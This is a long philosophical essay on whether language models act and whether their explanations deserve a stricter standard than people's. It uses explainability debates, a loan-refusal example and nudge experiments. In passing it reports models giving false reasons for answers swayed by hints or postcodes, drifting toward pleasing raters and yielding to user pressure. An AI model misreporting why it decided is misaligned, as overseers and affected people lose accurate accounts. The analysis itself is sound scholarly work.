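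Libet's students also had no reason to move at one moment instead of another, whereas a model has read the whole question before its reasoning begins. Someone who sees "7 × 8" may think of 56 before writing down any working. Her answer came from the question and her knowledge of multiplication, not from the working, and nobody would deny that it was her own. A model that settles on an easy answer immediately may be doing something similar.

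### Do the reasons make a difference?

Models do fairly well on the sensitivity requirement in the experiments that can test it. When GPT-4o chose flats for Macbeth, its choices followed the weights it had learned in training, so different weights would have led to different choices. In the maze, different reasoning led to different moves.

The hint experiments also show that a model's answer can be sensitive to something other than the reasons it gives. Suppose a model switches from "C" to "B" because of a hint and then defends "B" with an argument about chemistry. Removing the hint would change its answer back to "C". To find out whether the argument about chemistry also affected the answer, one would have to change the chemistry.

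Okcu and colleagues also describe the reverse of confabulation. In three cases, their model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. They suggest that models often have the information they need but fail to act on it, and that reasoning makes a model's move fit its beliefs and desires better.

Their evidence for this more general claim is rather weak. To measure the gap between belief and action, they had to infer the model's goals from its moves. Before the model reasoned, these estimates predicted only 29% of its moves in new situations, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. After it reasoned, they predicted 45%. Some of the apparent gap may therefore be due to the measurement. The three collisions are easier to interpret. The model walked into the wall even though it had a correct belief about the wall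 and could report it, so it would have passed a test of self-report alone.

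## Is it a double standard to ask more of AI than of people?

In 2018, a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK parliament, said that nobody should use an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks for some purposes. Yet judges, doctors and bank clerks make such decisions every day and can't always explain them either.

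Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, called this a double standard. Philosophers have developed the complaint that we ask more of AI than of ourselves most fully in the debate that followed, though that debate was about how much explanation decision-makers owe the people they decide about, not what makes something an action.

### The case against a double standard

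The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To justify a decision to the person it affects, one has to give reasons of the ordinary kind, for example that her income is too low for the loan.
2. Human deciders can give such reasons. They can't reveal the mental processes behind their decisions, and we don't require them to.
3. AI systems can give reasons of the same kind, or soon will.
4. Therefore, when the stakes are equal, we should not require more of AI systems, such as an account of their inner workings.

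Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, and ask what form the explanation should take. They rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, nobody asks about her neurons. Similarly, an insurer could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. She can understand that without knowing how the insurer's software works.

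Zerilli and colleagues take some of their evidence about people from courts. A review they cite found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways, although the great majority try hard to be impartial. A judge who has already decided what would be fair may search for a precedent to support that decision, and appeal courts seldom overturn a judge's opinion of whether a witness was believable. They also quote a researcher who says that human credit checkers rely heavily on the first few seconds and on how much they like the applicant, but this is a remark from a magazine article, not an experimental result.

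This supports the second premise well enough. The third is more doubtful, because an AI's reasons may be of the same kind as people's but less accurate. Morris and colleagues later found that people could describe quite well how much the features of a home had mattered to them, and GPT-4o did worse on a similar task until researchers trained it in self-report. In a later article, Zerilli says that an explanation in terms of reasons will often be enough if it tracks the system's behaviour, though some cases need a deeper one. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, reports Zerilli's proposal that such explanations should predict a system's decisions at least as well as people's explanations predict theirs. This holds AI and people to the same standard, which a particular AI system could fail.

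### Stakes, scale and blame

Zerilli and colleagues think the standard should depend on the stakes and not on who is deciding. Parole decisions need regular independent review, whether a person or a machine makes them, while a certificate may be enough for software that ranks web pages. They consider three reasons for being stricter with machines anyway.

If deciding about millions of people raises the stakes for an algorithm, it seems to do so for a supreme court or a head of state too. The number of people affected therefore doesn't seem to justify a separate standard for AI, although an algorithm used by every bank in a country does need closer scrutiny than one clerk.

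One argument for asking more of AI is that nobody can fine or imprison an algorithm. Zerilli and colleagues answer that we threaten people with punishment because their motives can lead them astray, and machines have no such motives. That answer is harder to defend now than it was in 2018, because a language model trained on people's ratings can learn to please its raters at the expense of accuracy. The answer also leaves out what punishment and compensation do for the victim.

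The last reason is that people often make important decisions in committees, whose members must justify themselves to each other. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that this guarantees good justifications. They cite an experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if she said she had to make copies, which is hardly a reason. They admit that a queue is not a high-level committee, but add that comparing one machine with a whole committee is unfair, since one person would also do worse than the committee.

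They allow one exception. If AI became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, stricter rules for it would probably be justified to get the best out of it.

### Malfunctions and unreadable systems

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard for two kinds of situation. The first is malfunctions. When Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people, the software that adjusted the plane's angle had been relying on a single faulty sensor. Anyone who wants to prevent another crash needs to know this fact about the design. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down would leave it out.

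Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that the same can be true of people. Some people with a neurological disorder swear at others involuntarily, and we explain this by the disorder, not by a wish to insult anyone. But we understand software much better than brains, can change it more easily, and are responsible for how we design it. Zerilli and colleagues agree that decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that if more transparency is feasible for algorithms, we should demand it.

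This is a good argument, but it may not apply to the systems people worry about most. The software on the plane was a conventional program that engineers had written and could read. The numbers inside a large neural network are much harder to interpret, so the same principle that would require an explanation from the simpler program might not require one from the network.

Their second argument is about systems of this unreadable kind, which they call proper black boxes. They imagine a neural network that recognises pictures of dogs from 1,200 input values, x₁ to x₁₂₀₀, each representing the colour of one pixel. Inside, the network combines these values into quantities such as

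x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

The network may be very accurate even though this quantity corresponds to nothing we could call a belief, such as the belief that dogs have four legs. Turning a certain pixel blue might have made the network answer "dog" for one picture but not for the next. On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs only if attributing them helps us predict what it does, so the network may have no reasons to report. A second program can produce a simpler explanation in words, but nobody can check whether that explanation is faithful to what the network did. That leaves only explanations in terms of the network's design.

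This may not be a *higher* standard. We ask about the design because we can't get reasons, and a person the network has misclassified will learn little from the formula above. The argument also applies less well to language models. If we assume that a model choosing between job applicants prefers experience, we can predict many of its choices. Attributing beliefs to the dog classifier doesn't let us predict as much.

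### Is what is good enough for people good enough for AI?

Hill (2024), in *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics*, is willing to grant that AI is at least as transparent as people, but he denies that this makes it a mistake to demand more transparency from AI. In his view, human opacity is acceptable because the hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly safe. They evolved slowly and in similar environments, so they are also stable and much the same in everybody. But AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data and for different goals.

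Hill's extreme example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's fear that an AI system might follow its instructions in a strange way and end up turning the universe into paper clips. No human official would do this, however little they understood their own motives. Hill's more ordinary worry is discrimination. He says people will go on being racist in predictable ways, but AI may find new ways to be racist and to hide it. A plausible explanation could then do harm by making a dangerous process look familiar.

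Hill denies that he is applying a double standard. If new kinds of humans appeared who were as varied and unpredictable as AI systems, he would not trust them with our decisions either. For him, trust depends on how stable, uniform and safe the hidden processes are.

He may be overestimating people. Human officials have organised famines and genocides, and people differ widely in how well they understand their own choices. Still, we have had a long time to learn how human judgement goes wrong, and appeals, second signatures and rules about conflicts of interest reflect that experience. We have much less experience of AI systems, and a new model can replace one we had only begun to understand.

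Hill's argument supports caution better than it shows what we should ask for. If plausible reasons can hide a dangerous process, asking for more reasons won't help. We would need to inspect the process or test the system in many situations, including unusual ones.

### Why human decisions seem easier to understand

Zerilli and colleagues suspected that people demand more of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms* (Young, 2022) describes experiments in which Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues tested a similar idea. Online participants read about a human expert or an algorithm that had to judge whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a scan showed disease, or whom to hire after a video interview. They then rated how well they understood the decision process. In all three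 cases, people who read about the human expert thought they understood it better.

Another group first had to explain how the expert or the algorithm would reach the decision, which tends to make people more realistic about what they know. Their ratings were lower for both, but especially for the expert. In some cases the difference between the expert and the algorithm disappeared.

Bonezzi and colleagues ran two further experiments to find the cause. In one, participants who were told that non-experts could easily judge a defendant's risk of reoffending felt they understood the human expert better, but not the algorithm. In the other, participants who thought about how they differed from a radiologist felt they understood the radiologist less well, but thinking about how they differed from an algorithm had no such effect. Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that we imagine how we would decide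 and assume that other people do the same.

We have some reason to imagine ourselves in a radiologist's place, since her mind is presumably more like ours than an algorithm is. But doing so can mislead us. In Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, observers made the same mistakes as the participants about what had affected the participants' ratings. Imagining ourselves in someone's place may help us predict what she will say about her decision more reliably than it helps us understand why she made it.

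Our concerns about AI and human decision-makers also depend on which we think about first. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a survey experiment on discrimination in recruitment, with more than 11,000 people in several European countries. People who thought about AI first were more worried about human recruiters, and those who thought about human recruiters first were less worried about AI.

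These experiments suggest that some of the extra suspicion of AI comes from an illusion about people. They don't show that stricter rules for AI are wrong, because a rule can be sensible even if many people support it for a bad reason. But Bonezzi and colleagues argue that holding algorithms to stricter standards than less accurate people may harm society. Young points out that this depends on the algorithms being more accurate, which would need separate evidence for hiring, medicine and criminal justice.

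### Who owes the explanation?

Several later replies question whether the explanation should come from the machine. In *Deep opacity and AI*, Müller (2025) considers a customer whose bank rejects her credit card application without saying why. When she asks for the reason, she wants a justification and not just a cause. Müller thinks we ask people and machines alike for justification only "to an extent", and ask for more when more is at stake. He also distinguishes systems that even experts can't understand from cases of "shallow opacity", where the bank could find out the reason but doesn't tell the customer. A bank can equally withhold the reasons for a clerk's decision.

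Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that what ultimately matters is that somebody can explain the decision. He would avoid systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people only to check the output. But he thinks an opaque system can support even high-risk decisions if it has the right role. Presumably a doctor could use one to decide which scans to look at first, then explain her diagnosis from the scan itself.

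Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that deciders have duties of consideration towards the people they decide about, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates those duties. On this view, a bank can wrong an applicant by how it uses a system, whatever we think of the system itself. Peters objects to the comparison between people and AI, arguing that people who give a reason often make it true by later acting on it.

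None of these arguments depends on whether an AI system acts. Buijsman could make the same recommendation about a system that plainly does not act, and so could Grant and colleagues.

### Acting and being trusted

We therefore need to separate the standard for what counts as acting from the standard for what we may trust or put to use. Someone who flies a plane without a licence breaks the law and endangers the passengers, and no airline would hire her, but she is still acting when she flies the plane.

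The standard for trust can reasonably vary with how much harm a mistake could do, how many people a decision affects, and how easily somebody can correct it. An airline asks more of a pilot than a restaurant asks of a waiter, because a pilot's mistakes can kill people. Differences between people and AI in any of these respects can justify different rules.

Whether something counts as acting does not depend on how much is at stake. A clerk who approves a loan of 500 pounds is acting in the same sense as one who approves a loan of five million, even if the second needs a colleague's signature. If we say that a false explanation disqualifies a model but not a person, we need to name a difference between them that bears on whether their behaviour is action. The model's greater danger is not such a difference, since Hill's paper-clip machine would be no less an agent because it threatened everybody.

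Some of the differences raised in the transparency debate bear on action. If attributing beliefs and desires to the dog classifier doesn't help us predict anything, that is a reason to doubt that it acts, at least on Dennett's view of belief. But the objection is then that the classifier has no reasons, not that it reports them badly. Instability could matter too. Goldstein and Levinstein worried that a single model may behave so inconsistently that we can't attribute any goal to it, which would count against saying that the model acts. The instability Hill describes is that AI systems differ from one another and change from year to year, which doesn't count against saying that a particular model acts.

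We can also hold people and AI to the same standard and still ask for more evidence from AI. A bank lets only the account holder withdraw money, but a clerk may ask a stranger for her passport and not ask a customer he has known for twenty years. Similarly, we already have plenty of evidence that people act, so we may fairly examine a new kind of system more closely. This does not justify treating a failure as decisive against the system when we would overlook the same failure in a person.

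### A loan refused twice

Suppose Nadia applies to a bank for a loan, and a clerk rejects her application. He writes that her income is too low, and he believes it. But he approved several people with the same income that week, and he disliked Nadia because she came in wearing paint-stained overalls. She then applies to a second bank, where a language model reads applications and decides them under the bank's written policy. The model also rejects her, and the explanation it generates is that her income is too low. When the bank reruns her application with only the postcode changed, the model approves it.

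The clerk acted when he refused Nadia, even though he explained the refusal falsely. He was trying to protect the bank from bad loans, and he would have approved her if she had earned twice as much. The refusal was his action whether the overalls made him believe that she was unreliable or influenced him more directly.

We should ask the same questions about the model. If we double the income on Nadia's application, does it approve her? If we change the bank's policy so that a steady job is enough, do its decisions change to match? If the answer to both is yes, its decisions depend on the applicant's income and the bank's policy much as the clerk's do. The model may still lack beliefs and desires, in which case it did not act, but its false statement about Nadia's income can't establish that it lacks them any more than the clerk's can establish that the clerk does.

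A third bank might use a simple formula that adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments. The formula is fully transparent, and the bank can tell Nadia exactly why she failed and how many points she needed. Few people would say that the formula acts. The clerk did act, without being transparent, so transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting.

When the question is one of trust, though, it can be fair to ask more of a model than of a person. Suppose the second bank runs 1,000 old applications through the model twice, changing only the postcode, and the decision changes in 60 of them. It can't easily do this with the clerk, who might recognise an application he had already seen. A regulator could reasonably require the test for the model alone, since the bank can easily run it and learn something important.

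Scale is another reason to ask more of AI. Suppose the clerk and the model are each arbitrary about 6% of applications. A clerk who decides 2,000 a year would affect 120 of them, while a model that decides two million would affect 120,000. Nadia can also apply at another branch, where the clerk may not mind her overalls, but if every bank uses the same model, her postcode will count against her everywhere. We would need to watch a clerk with that much influence just as closely.

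The remedies also differ. Nadia can complain to the clerk's manager, who can ask him about the decision and look at the file. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) points out that designers have to plan for explanations in advance, because a system that deletes its data can't produce one later.

A bank may therefore have to require records from the model that it would not require from the clerk. But once the bank finds the fault with postcodes, it can correct the model for every future applicant at once, which it could not do by training its clerks.

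Sometimes it is fair to ask more of people. The same 2017 paper suggests that the law might do so in some situations, and says that AI systems do not feel the social pressures that can sway people's decisions. That now looks too generous to AI, since most of the models Wu tested gave in when a user openly pressed them. But a bank can still sensibly forbid a clerk to decide on his brother's loan, a rule it doesn't need for a model because a model has no relatives.

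Banks may not be the best judges of how much explanation to ask for. Harvard's D3 institute describes a lending experiment in which some participants had a financial interest in the lender's profits. When the researchers drew attention to fairness, these participants were about 10 percentage points more likely than neutrally paid ones to skip an explanation of the AI's recommendation. The gap almost vanished when the researchers replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, so participants seem to have been avoiding what they might learn about discrimination. The second bank could also prefer not to know about the postcodes. If so, somebody else has to insist on the test, and they can do that without first deciding whether the model acted when it refused Nadia.

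## Which differences between people and AI could justify different verdicts?

The clerk and the model that refused Nadia a loan both gave false explanations for the refusal. Anyone who thinks only the clerk acted has to name a difference in how their behaviour comes about, not just in how far we should trust or blame them. There are at least five candidates: people may go wrong only occasionally, commit themselves to the reasons they give, explain themselves in words that are more than imitation, share a biology, and have lives to lose.

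### How easily do irrelevant details sway people and models?

The order of the names affected the manager's choice only because Moreno and Shaw were equally qualified. Perhaps most human failures are similar small exceptions in behaviour that otherwise follows reasons. If a model chooses by the order of the names whatever the files contain, its reasons do not control what it does. That would be a difference in causation, so a critic could fairly treat the two cases differently.

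To find out, we need to give people and models the same test. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) did this in an online shop. Seventeen models looked at pairs of similar products, such as two sets of headphones, and put the better one in the basket. On some trials the researchers added a nudge to one product's page, such as "This product is a best seller!" Thirty people each made 50 choices between the same pairs.

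The table shows, for people and four of the models, how many percentage points each factor added to the chance of choosing a product.

| | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| o3 | 13.4 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |

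An order effect of 4 points means that people chose the product they saw first about 52% of the time. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first product about 94% of the time, and the products' features hardly affected its choice. This small model is the kind of case the critic has in mind, and it fails the sensitivity requirement on this task.

The other models are harder to judge. Cherep and colleagues conclude that models are more biased than people on every factor they measured. But a high rating and a low price are both good reasons to choose a product when somebody asks for the better one, so o3 followed reasons more consistently than people did. Even the most effective nudge, a statement that the review site Wirecutter had made the product its top pick, would be decent evidence if it were true. The nudges also had a larger effect on people than on nine of the 17 models.

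The human figures don't show that people were mostly following reasons either. Only the effect of the nudges was statistically significant. People may have had tastes that the researchers didn't measure, or may not have cared much which headphones they chose.

The order in which the models saw the products had a significant effect on four of the 17 models when ratings could differ, and on 13 when ratings were equal. Most of these models therefore behaved rather like the manager, relying on position when they had less else to go on. GPT-5 and Llama 4 Scout were exceptions, showing an effect only when ratings could differ. The researchers did not test people on the equally rated pairs, but Nisbett and Wilson's study of shoppers shows that position can influence people too.

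Six of the models also made choices for users with stated preferences. When the prompt said that the user did not trust experts, expert recommendations lost nearly all their influence. When it said that the user was on a tight budget, price dominated. The models' choices depended on the reasons they had been given, though crudely. One stated preference tended to outweigh everything else, and whether a product was cheaper mattered much more than the size of the price difference.

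A second comparison used a game in which each player picks one of several baskets of hidden prizes and can spend points to uncover what is in them. Cherep et al. (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, found that models generally responded to nudges far more than people did. People accepted a preselected basket 88% of the time, compared with 99% to 100% for several models (Dolan, 2026, *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*).

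Accepting it was usually sensible, however, because the preselected basket was the one with the most prizes. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that people earned about 175 points in these rounds, while four of the models earned about 180. But most models were more easily misled than people. In another version of the game, the researchers made some of the information cheaper to uncover. When that information pointed towards a poor choice, people used it 57% of the time, while most models used it 83% to 100% of the time. This is a weakness in those models, although a low price is some reason to look at something first.

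Those models are now fairly old. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested six newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by having them buy groceries for a dinner with friends. For each of six items, such as milk or tomatoes, a model chose between two products, one of which was the target of a nudge. Without the nudge, it would have chosen that product half the time. When the shop had already selected the product, models kept it 92% of the time without written reasoning and 86% with it. When a label said the product had the highest customer satisfaction, they chose it 96% of the time without written reasoning and 98% with it. Halimeh and colleagues report that people in the original version of this experiment were less responsive to both nudges.

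The newer models still had the problem. But the user hadn't said which tomatoes to buy, and someone with no preference can reasonably keep whatever is already in the basket. Preselecting cow's milk for a user who is allergic to it would be a better test. The results also varied a lot with the settings. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% of the time with it.

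This difference is relevant to the verdict because it concerns what controls behaviour. It justifies a harsher verdict on GPT-4.1 Nano in the online shop, but not on AI in general, because models differ so much and most of the tests give little or no reason to resist the nudge.

### Can giving a reason make it true?

Suppose the manager's colleagues remember her saying that she chose Moreno for his experience. When she fills another post a week later, she looks at experience first because she has said that it matters. She picks the more experienced applicant, who is at the bottom of the list. Her explanation was false when she gave it, but it now describes fairly well how she chooses.

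Peters thinks that this happens often and that it undermines the comparison between human and AI explanations. He draws on "mindshaping", the idea that when people say what they believe or why they did something, they both describe themselves and commit to thinking and acting accordingly. Others may criticise them if they don't. In this way, an invented explanation can become a cause of what the person does next.

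Peters finds some support in research on choice blindness. People who accept a swapped face tend to choose that face later. In a study of political opinions that he describes, some people accepted a false report of their own answer. Their opinions shifted to match it, and the shift was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for the answer.

He also argues, more indirectly, that people must be fairly reliable about their reasons. If they were usually wrong, they would often fail to live up to the reasons they gave, and we would constantly hear complaints about inconsistency, which we don't. This seems too optimistic, because many inconsistencies go unnoticed when nobody tests for them, for example by giving the manager the same shortlist again with the names reversed.

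Peters considers an AI program that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. A second program, which explains the predictions, gives a prisoner's age as the decisive factor when it was really his ethnicity. The second program cannot change the first, so the explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. A parole officer who made the same mistake might start paying attention to age because she had said it mattered.

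That described many systems well in 2022, but a language model can both make the decision and write the explanation. Whatever it writes becomes part of the text it works from, so a stated reason can affect what it does later in the same conversation. In the maze experiment, for instance, the model usually made a different move when researchers replaced its reasoning.

The explanation can also affect later conversations if the model keeps notes. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) compares a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to know what he is doing. Developers now routinely give agents similar notes, such as a written plan, a task list or a summary of earlier work. If the bank's model records that it refused Nadia because of her income, and reads this before considering the next applicant,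 the explanation may influence that decision too.

The shopping experiment suggests that such a record could strongly influence a model's decisions, since a single sentence about the user's budget changed most of the models' choices. But the researchers wrote that sentence, and it described the user. A direct test of Peters's claim would keep the model's own explanation in the notes, delete it, or replace it with a different one, and check whether the model's decisions about the next hundred applicants changed to match.

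Peters could reply that following a note is not the same as keeping a commitment, because the model might follow a forged note just as readily and would feel no embarrassment at ignoring a real one. But the people who accepted a false report of their political opinions were also following a kind of forged note. The lack of embarrassment may be a real difference. A person who goes back on her stated reasons has colleagues who remember them and a reputation to protect, and it is unclear whether a model has anything equivalent.

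Some of this pressure can come from other people. Peters mentions the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure's argument that institutions such as courts help correct the mistakes of individual judges. A bank could likewise compare its model's decisions with its explanations and correct the model when the two don't match. Peters limits his claim to single systems, so it doesn't cover a bank and a model working together.

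Many businesses still run a model separately on each case, with no record of the others. Peters is right about those systems. The model's answer to Nadia has no effect on its answer to the next applicant.

But even where the difference holds, it can't settle whether the original behaviour was an action, because it only arises afterwards. Peters accepts that nobody can change what caused a past decision. The manager had already ticked Moreno's name when she mentioned his experience, so her remark did not cause that choice, even if it guides later ones. If her first choice was an action, something other than the remark made it one. The ability to bind oneself matters for predicting what somebody will do, and so for trusting them. It also matters for responsibility as Keshet understands it.

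### Do models borrow their explanations from people?

A language model has learned from text in which people explain their decisions. Managers who have just hired someone tend to mention experience, so a model that has just chosen Moreno will probably mention it too, and might do so whatever had produced its choice. On this view, the model's explanation is an imitation of how people talk rather than a failed attempt to describe itself, and anything true in it about the model is there by luck.

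Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that models copy people's preferences as well as their explanations. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two imaginary currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that were worth the same. In some sessions, they also told the models that people had preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which suggests that people like Tenits for some reason other than their value. The models then chose between a fixed sum in one currency and a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. The models took the fixed sum more often when it was in the currency that people preferred.

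In the next experiment, the models read that people had preferred *12* Tenits to *11* Tanas. That choice is almost no evidence of which currency people like, because anyone would rather have 12 of something than 11 of something equally valuable. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. In its written answers, GPT-4o inferred every time that people preferred Tenits.

Yechiam and Tarabeih also tested loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Their measure, λ, is 1 if losses and gains count equally and 2 if losses count twice as much. The models read the abstract of one of three scientific papers and then accepted or rejected a series of coin-toss bets. One paper had found an average λ of 1.96 in people, and another had found 1.07. GPT-4o bet as if its λ were 1.79 after reading the first abstract and 1.04 after reading the second.

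If a bet wins $6 or loses $5, a λ of 1.79 makes the loss count as $8.95 (5 × 1.79), which is more than the gain, so the model should refuse. With a λ of 1.04, the loss counts as $5.20, so the model should accept. GPT-4o had apparently picked up loss aversion from a paper that described it as a bias. Qwen's values differed in the same direction but by much less, at 1.17 and 1.05.

The loss aversion result is weaker than it looks, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information in the abstract. A model that bets like the people in the abstract may just be following that instruction. But in an experiment without the instruction, the models still copied the betting of people in an invented study, to about the same extent whether the study had 43 participants or 10,583.

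When the fixed sum was worth as much as the lottery, 37.5% of the sessions followed the reported preference for a currency, but only 17% did when following it meant giving up half the value. The models' choices evidently depended on how much they could win as well as on what people had done.

These experiments tested choices, not explanations. No people took part, so we can't tell how many would have made the same mistakes. The experiments also complicate the critic's case. If a model prefers Tenits because it has read that people prefer them, and says so, it has copied its preference but described the cause correctly. A tourist who picks the restaurant with the longest queue is also copying other people, and she is certainly acting.

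Models also don't always choose as people do. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models for several human biases. An irrelevant number pulled their estimates towards it, as it does with people. But describing the same options as gains or as losses shifted their choices in the opposite direction from people's. All seven also leaned away from loss aversion, although the five questions used to measure it gave quite different results. According to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), earlier studies disagree about whether models prefer to keep things as they are or to change them.

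This gives the critic a better argument. If a model chooses differently from people but explains its choices in the words people use, its explanations will often be wrong. For example, a model that takes a risky bet because of a quirk in its training may still give the thrill of winning as its reason.

People borrow their explanations too. The participants and observers in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment apparently relied on the same common beliefs about why people like each other. People learn such beliefs from parents, friends and novels.

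People still differ from models here because the common beliefs they apply to themselves are beliefs about people. Someone who doesn't know why she likes an applicant can guess how a typical person would react, and she is likely to be roughly right because she is fairly typical. A model that relies on the same beliefs applies a theory about people to a different kind of thing. It may often be right, but there is less reason to expect it to be.

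That makes borrowed explanations a worse guide to models than to people, but the difference is one of degree. Both people and models also seem to draw on more than borrowed beliefs, since both can describe some of their own preferences better than an outsider could. How much of an explanation is borrowed varies, and a borrowed explanation does not settle what caused the behaviour. The model's mention of experience is therefore poor evidence that experience played a part, though it may have.

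### Reasoning from our own case

Each of us knows what it is like to want a drink and get up to fetch one. Other people have brains and bodies like ours, which developed in much the same way, so it is reasonable to think that wanting a drink moves them too. When one of them explains herself badly, we don't doubt that she has wants, because we know from our own case that someone can have reasons and be wrong about them.

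We can't reason this way about a language model. It has no thirst and no brain, and its training explains why it sounds like us. As Barandiaran and Almendros point out, a model learns how words like "mother" or "forest" go together only from what people have written. A stranger who says she wanted to help gives us some evidence that she has wants like ours, but a model trained on millions of sentences like hers would produce the same words whether or not it had any wants.

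Similar behaviour can also have different causes. Psychologists often say that people accept defaults because comparing the alternatives takes effort. Halimeh and colleagues note that models accept defaults without these human limits, and suggest that the cause may instead lie in the models' training.

This argument can justify different verdicts on the same failure. With the invented figures from earlier, one false explanation lowered the probability that a model is an agent from 50% to 20%. If we begin 99.9% sure that the clerk is an agent, applying the same rule to the same mistake lowers this only to about 99.6%, which makes no practical difference.

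However, almost all of the difference was there before the clerk or the model explained anything, so the false explanation did not reveal that only the clerk acts. A critic who relies on this argument should therefore say that we have little reason to think models are agents to begin with, and spend less time on the models' mistakes.

Acting can't require biology like ours, either. An octopus has a very different nervous system, but if it unscrews a jar to reach the crab inside, few people would deny that it acted. We judge by its behavior. If the crab is in another jar, the octopus goes to that one, and if the jar is empty, it soon loses interest.

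The octopus did not learn this behaviour from human writing, so it is better evidence than a model's conversation. This is a reason to rely less on what models say and more on tests that sounding human would not help them pass. A model can say that it cares about experience because people say they do. But repeating what people say won't by itself make the model switch from Shaw to Moreno when Shaw's file changes from nine years of experience to none.

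The argument from our own case is therefore about evidence. It gives us good reason to be more confident about people than about models, and to keep testing models after we would have stopped testing a person. It doesn't show that the process behind the model's refusal lacked anything present in the clerk's.

### Must an agent have something to lose?

A bacterium that swims towards sugar will die if it gets no food. It constantly rebuilds itself from what it takes in, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks. Nothing is good or bad for a language model in this sense. It will still exist tomorrow whether it refuses Nadia, approves her or gives an irrelevant reply.

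Barandiaran and Almendros think that this is why language models are not agents. They use an account that Barandiaran and others had developed to fit everything from bacteria to people, on which an agent must meet three conditions:

- **Individuality.** It produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so marks itself off from its surroundings.
- **Normativity.** It has its own standards of success and failure, which come from what it needs to keep going.
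- **Interactional asymmetry.** It is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, and adjusts them to meet those standards. A patient whose nurse turns him over in bed benefits from the movement, but he is not the one acting.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a person is a body that needs food to survive and also a network of habits, projects and relationships that last only as long as she keeps them up. Someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles over a sentence because writing badly would be a failure by her own standards. A model's standards, by contrast, come from the error that its developers chose to minimise in training. Barandiaran and Almendros describe the model as "purpose-structured" by the purposeful texts it learned from, without having a purpose.

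The proposal about stakes is the most serious of the five, because it is directly about what makes behaviour an action. On this view, the same movement can be an action in a system that has something at stake and a mere operation in one that doesn't.

Some of the supporting details are out of date. Barandiaran and Almendros say that models never notice their own mistakes unless someone prompts them, but coding agents now test their own work and try something else when it fails, without waiting for the user. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that memory, planning and tools bring a model closer to being the source of what it does. They argue that this isn't enough without individuality and normativity. Those conditions don't depend on how capable a model is, so a model could run a company for a year and still have nothing of its own at stake.

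One could try to give an AI something to lose. Imagine an agent that pays for its own computing from an account, takes on jobs to keep the account full, and shuts down for good if the money runs out. It has to act well to keep running, and it might turn down a job because the client pays late. Barandiaran and Almendros could object that it still doesn't make its own parts, and that its designers decided what would count as failure. But people don't choose to need food, either. If we are still unsure whether this agent genuinely acts, the reason is probably not that it has too little at stake.

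Barandiaran and Almendros also require that goals come from the agent, but the manager wants an experienced colleague because her employer told her to look for one. They can reply that she made this goal her own when she took the job, that the job is part of a life she is trying to sustain, and that she can resign. That is a good answer, and no present model has quite this relation to its goals. But it explains why the choice matters to her, not how her wish for an experienced colleague led her to tick a name.

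A causal theorist will say that action requires only that the agent's reasons cause the movement in the right way. The climber is alive, sustains himself, and has a great deal to lose on that rock face, but he is not acting when his hands open. Having something at stake may be necessary for having reasons at all, but it doesn't show that those reasons caused a particular movement in the right way.

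Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that the answer depends on one's theory of mind. If thinking means drawing inferences from representations of the world, they say, it is hard to deny that language models are agents. The philosopher Luciano Floridi counts them as agents, though without intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros find such theories too generous, because not every output of a system is an action. A defender of AI agency can agree and still deny that an agent needs a living body.

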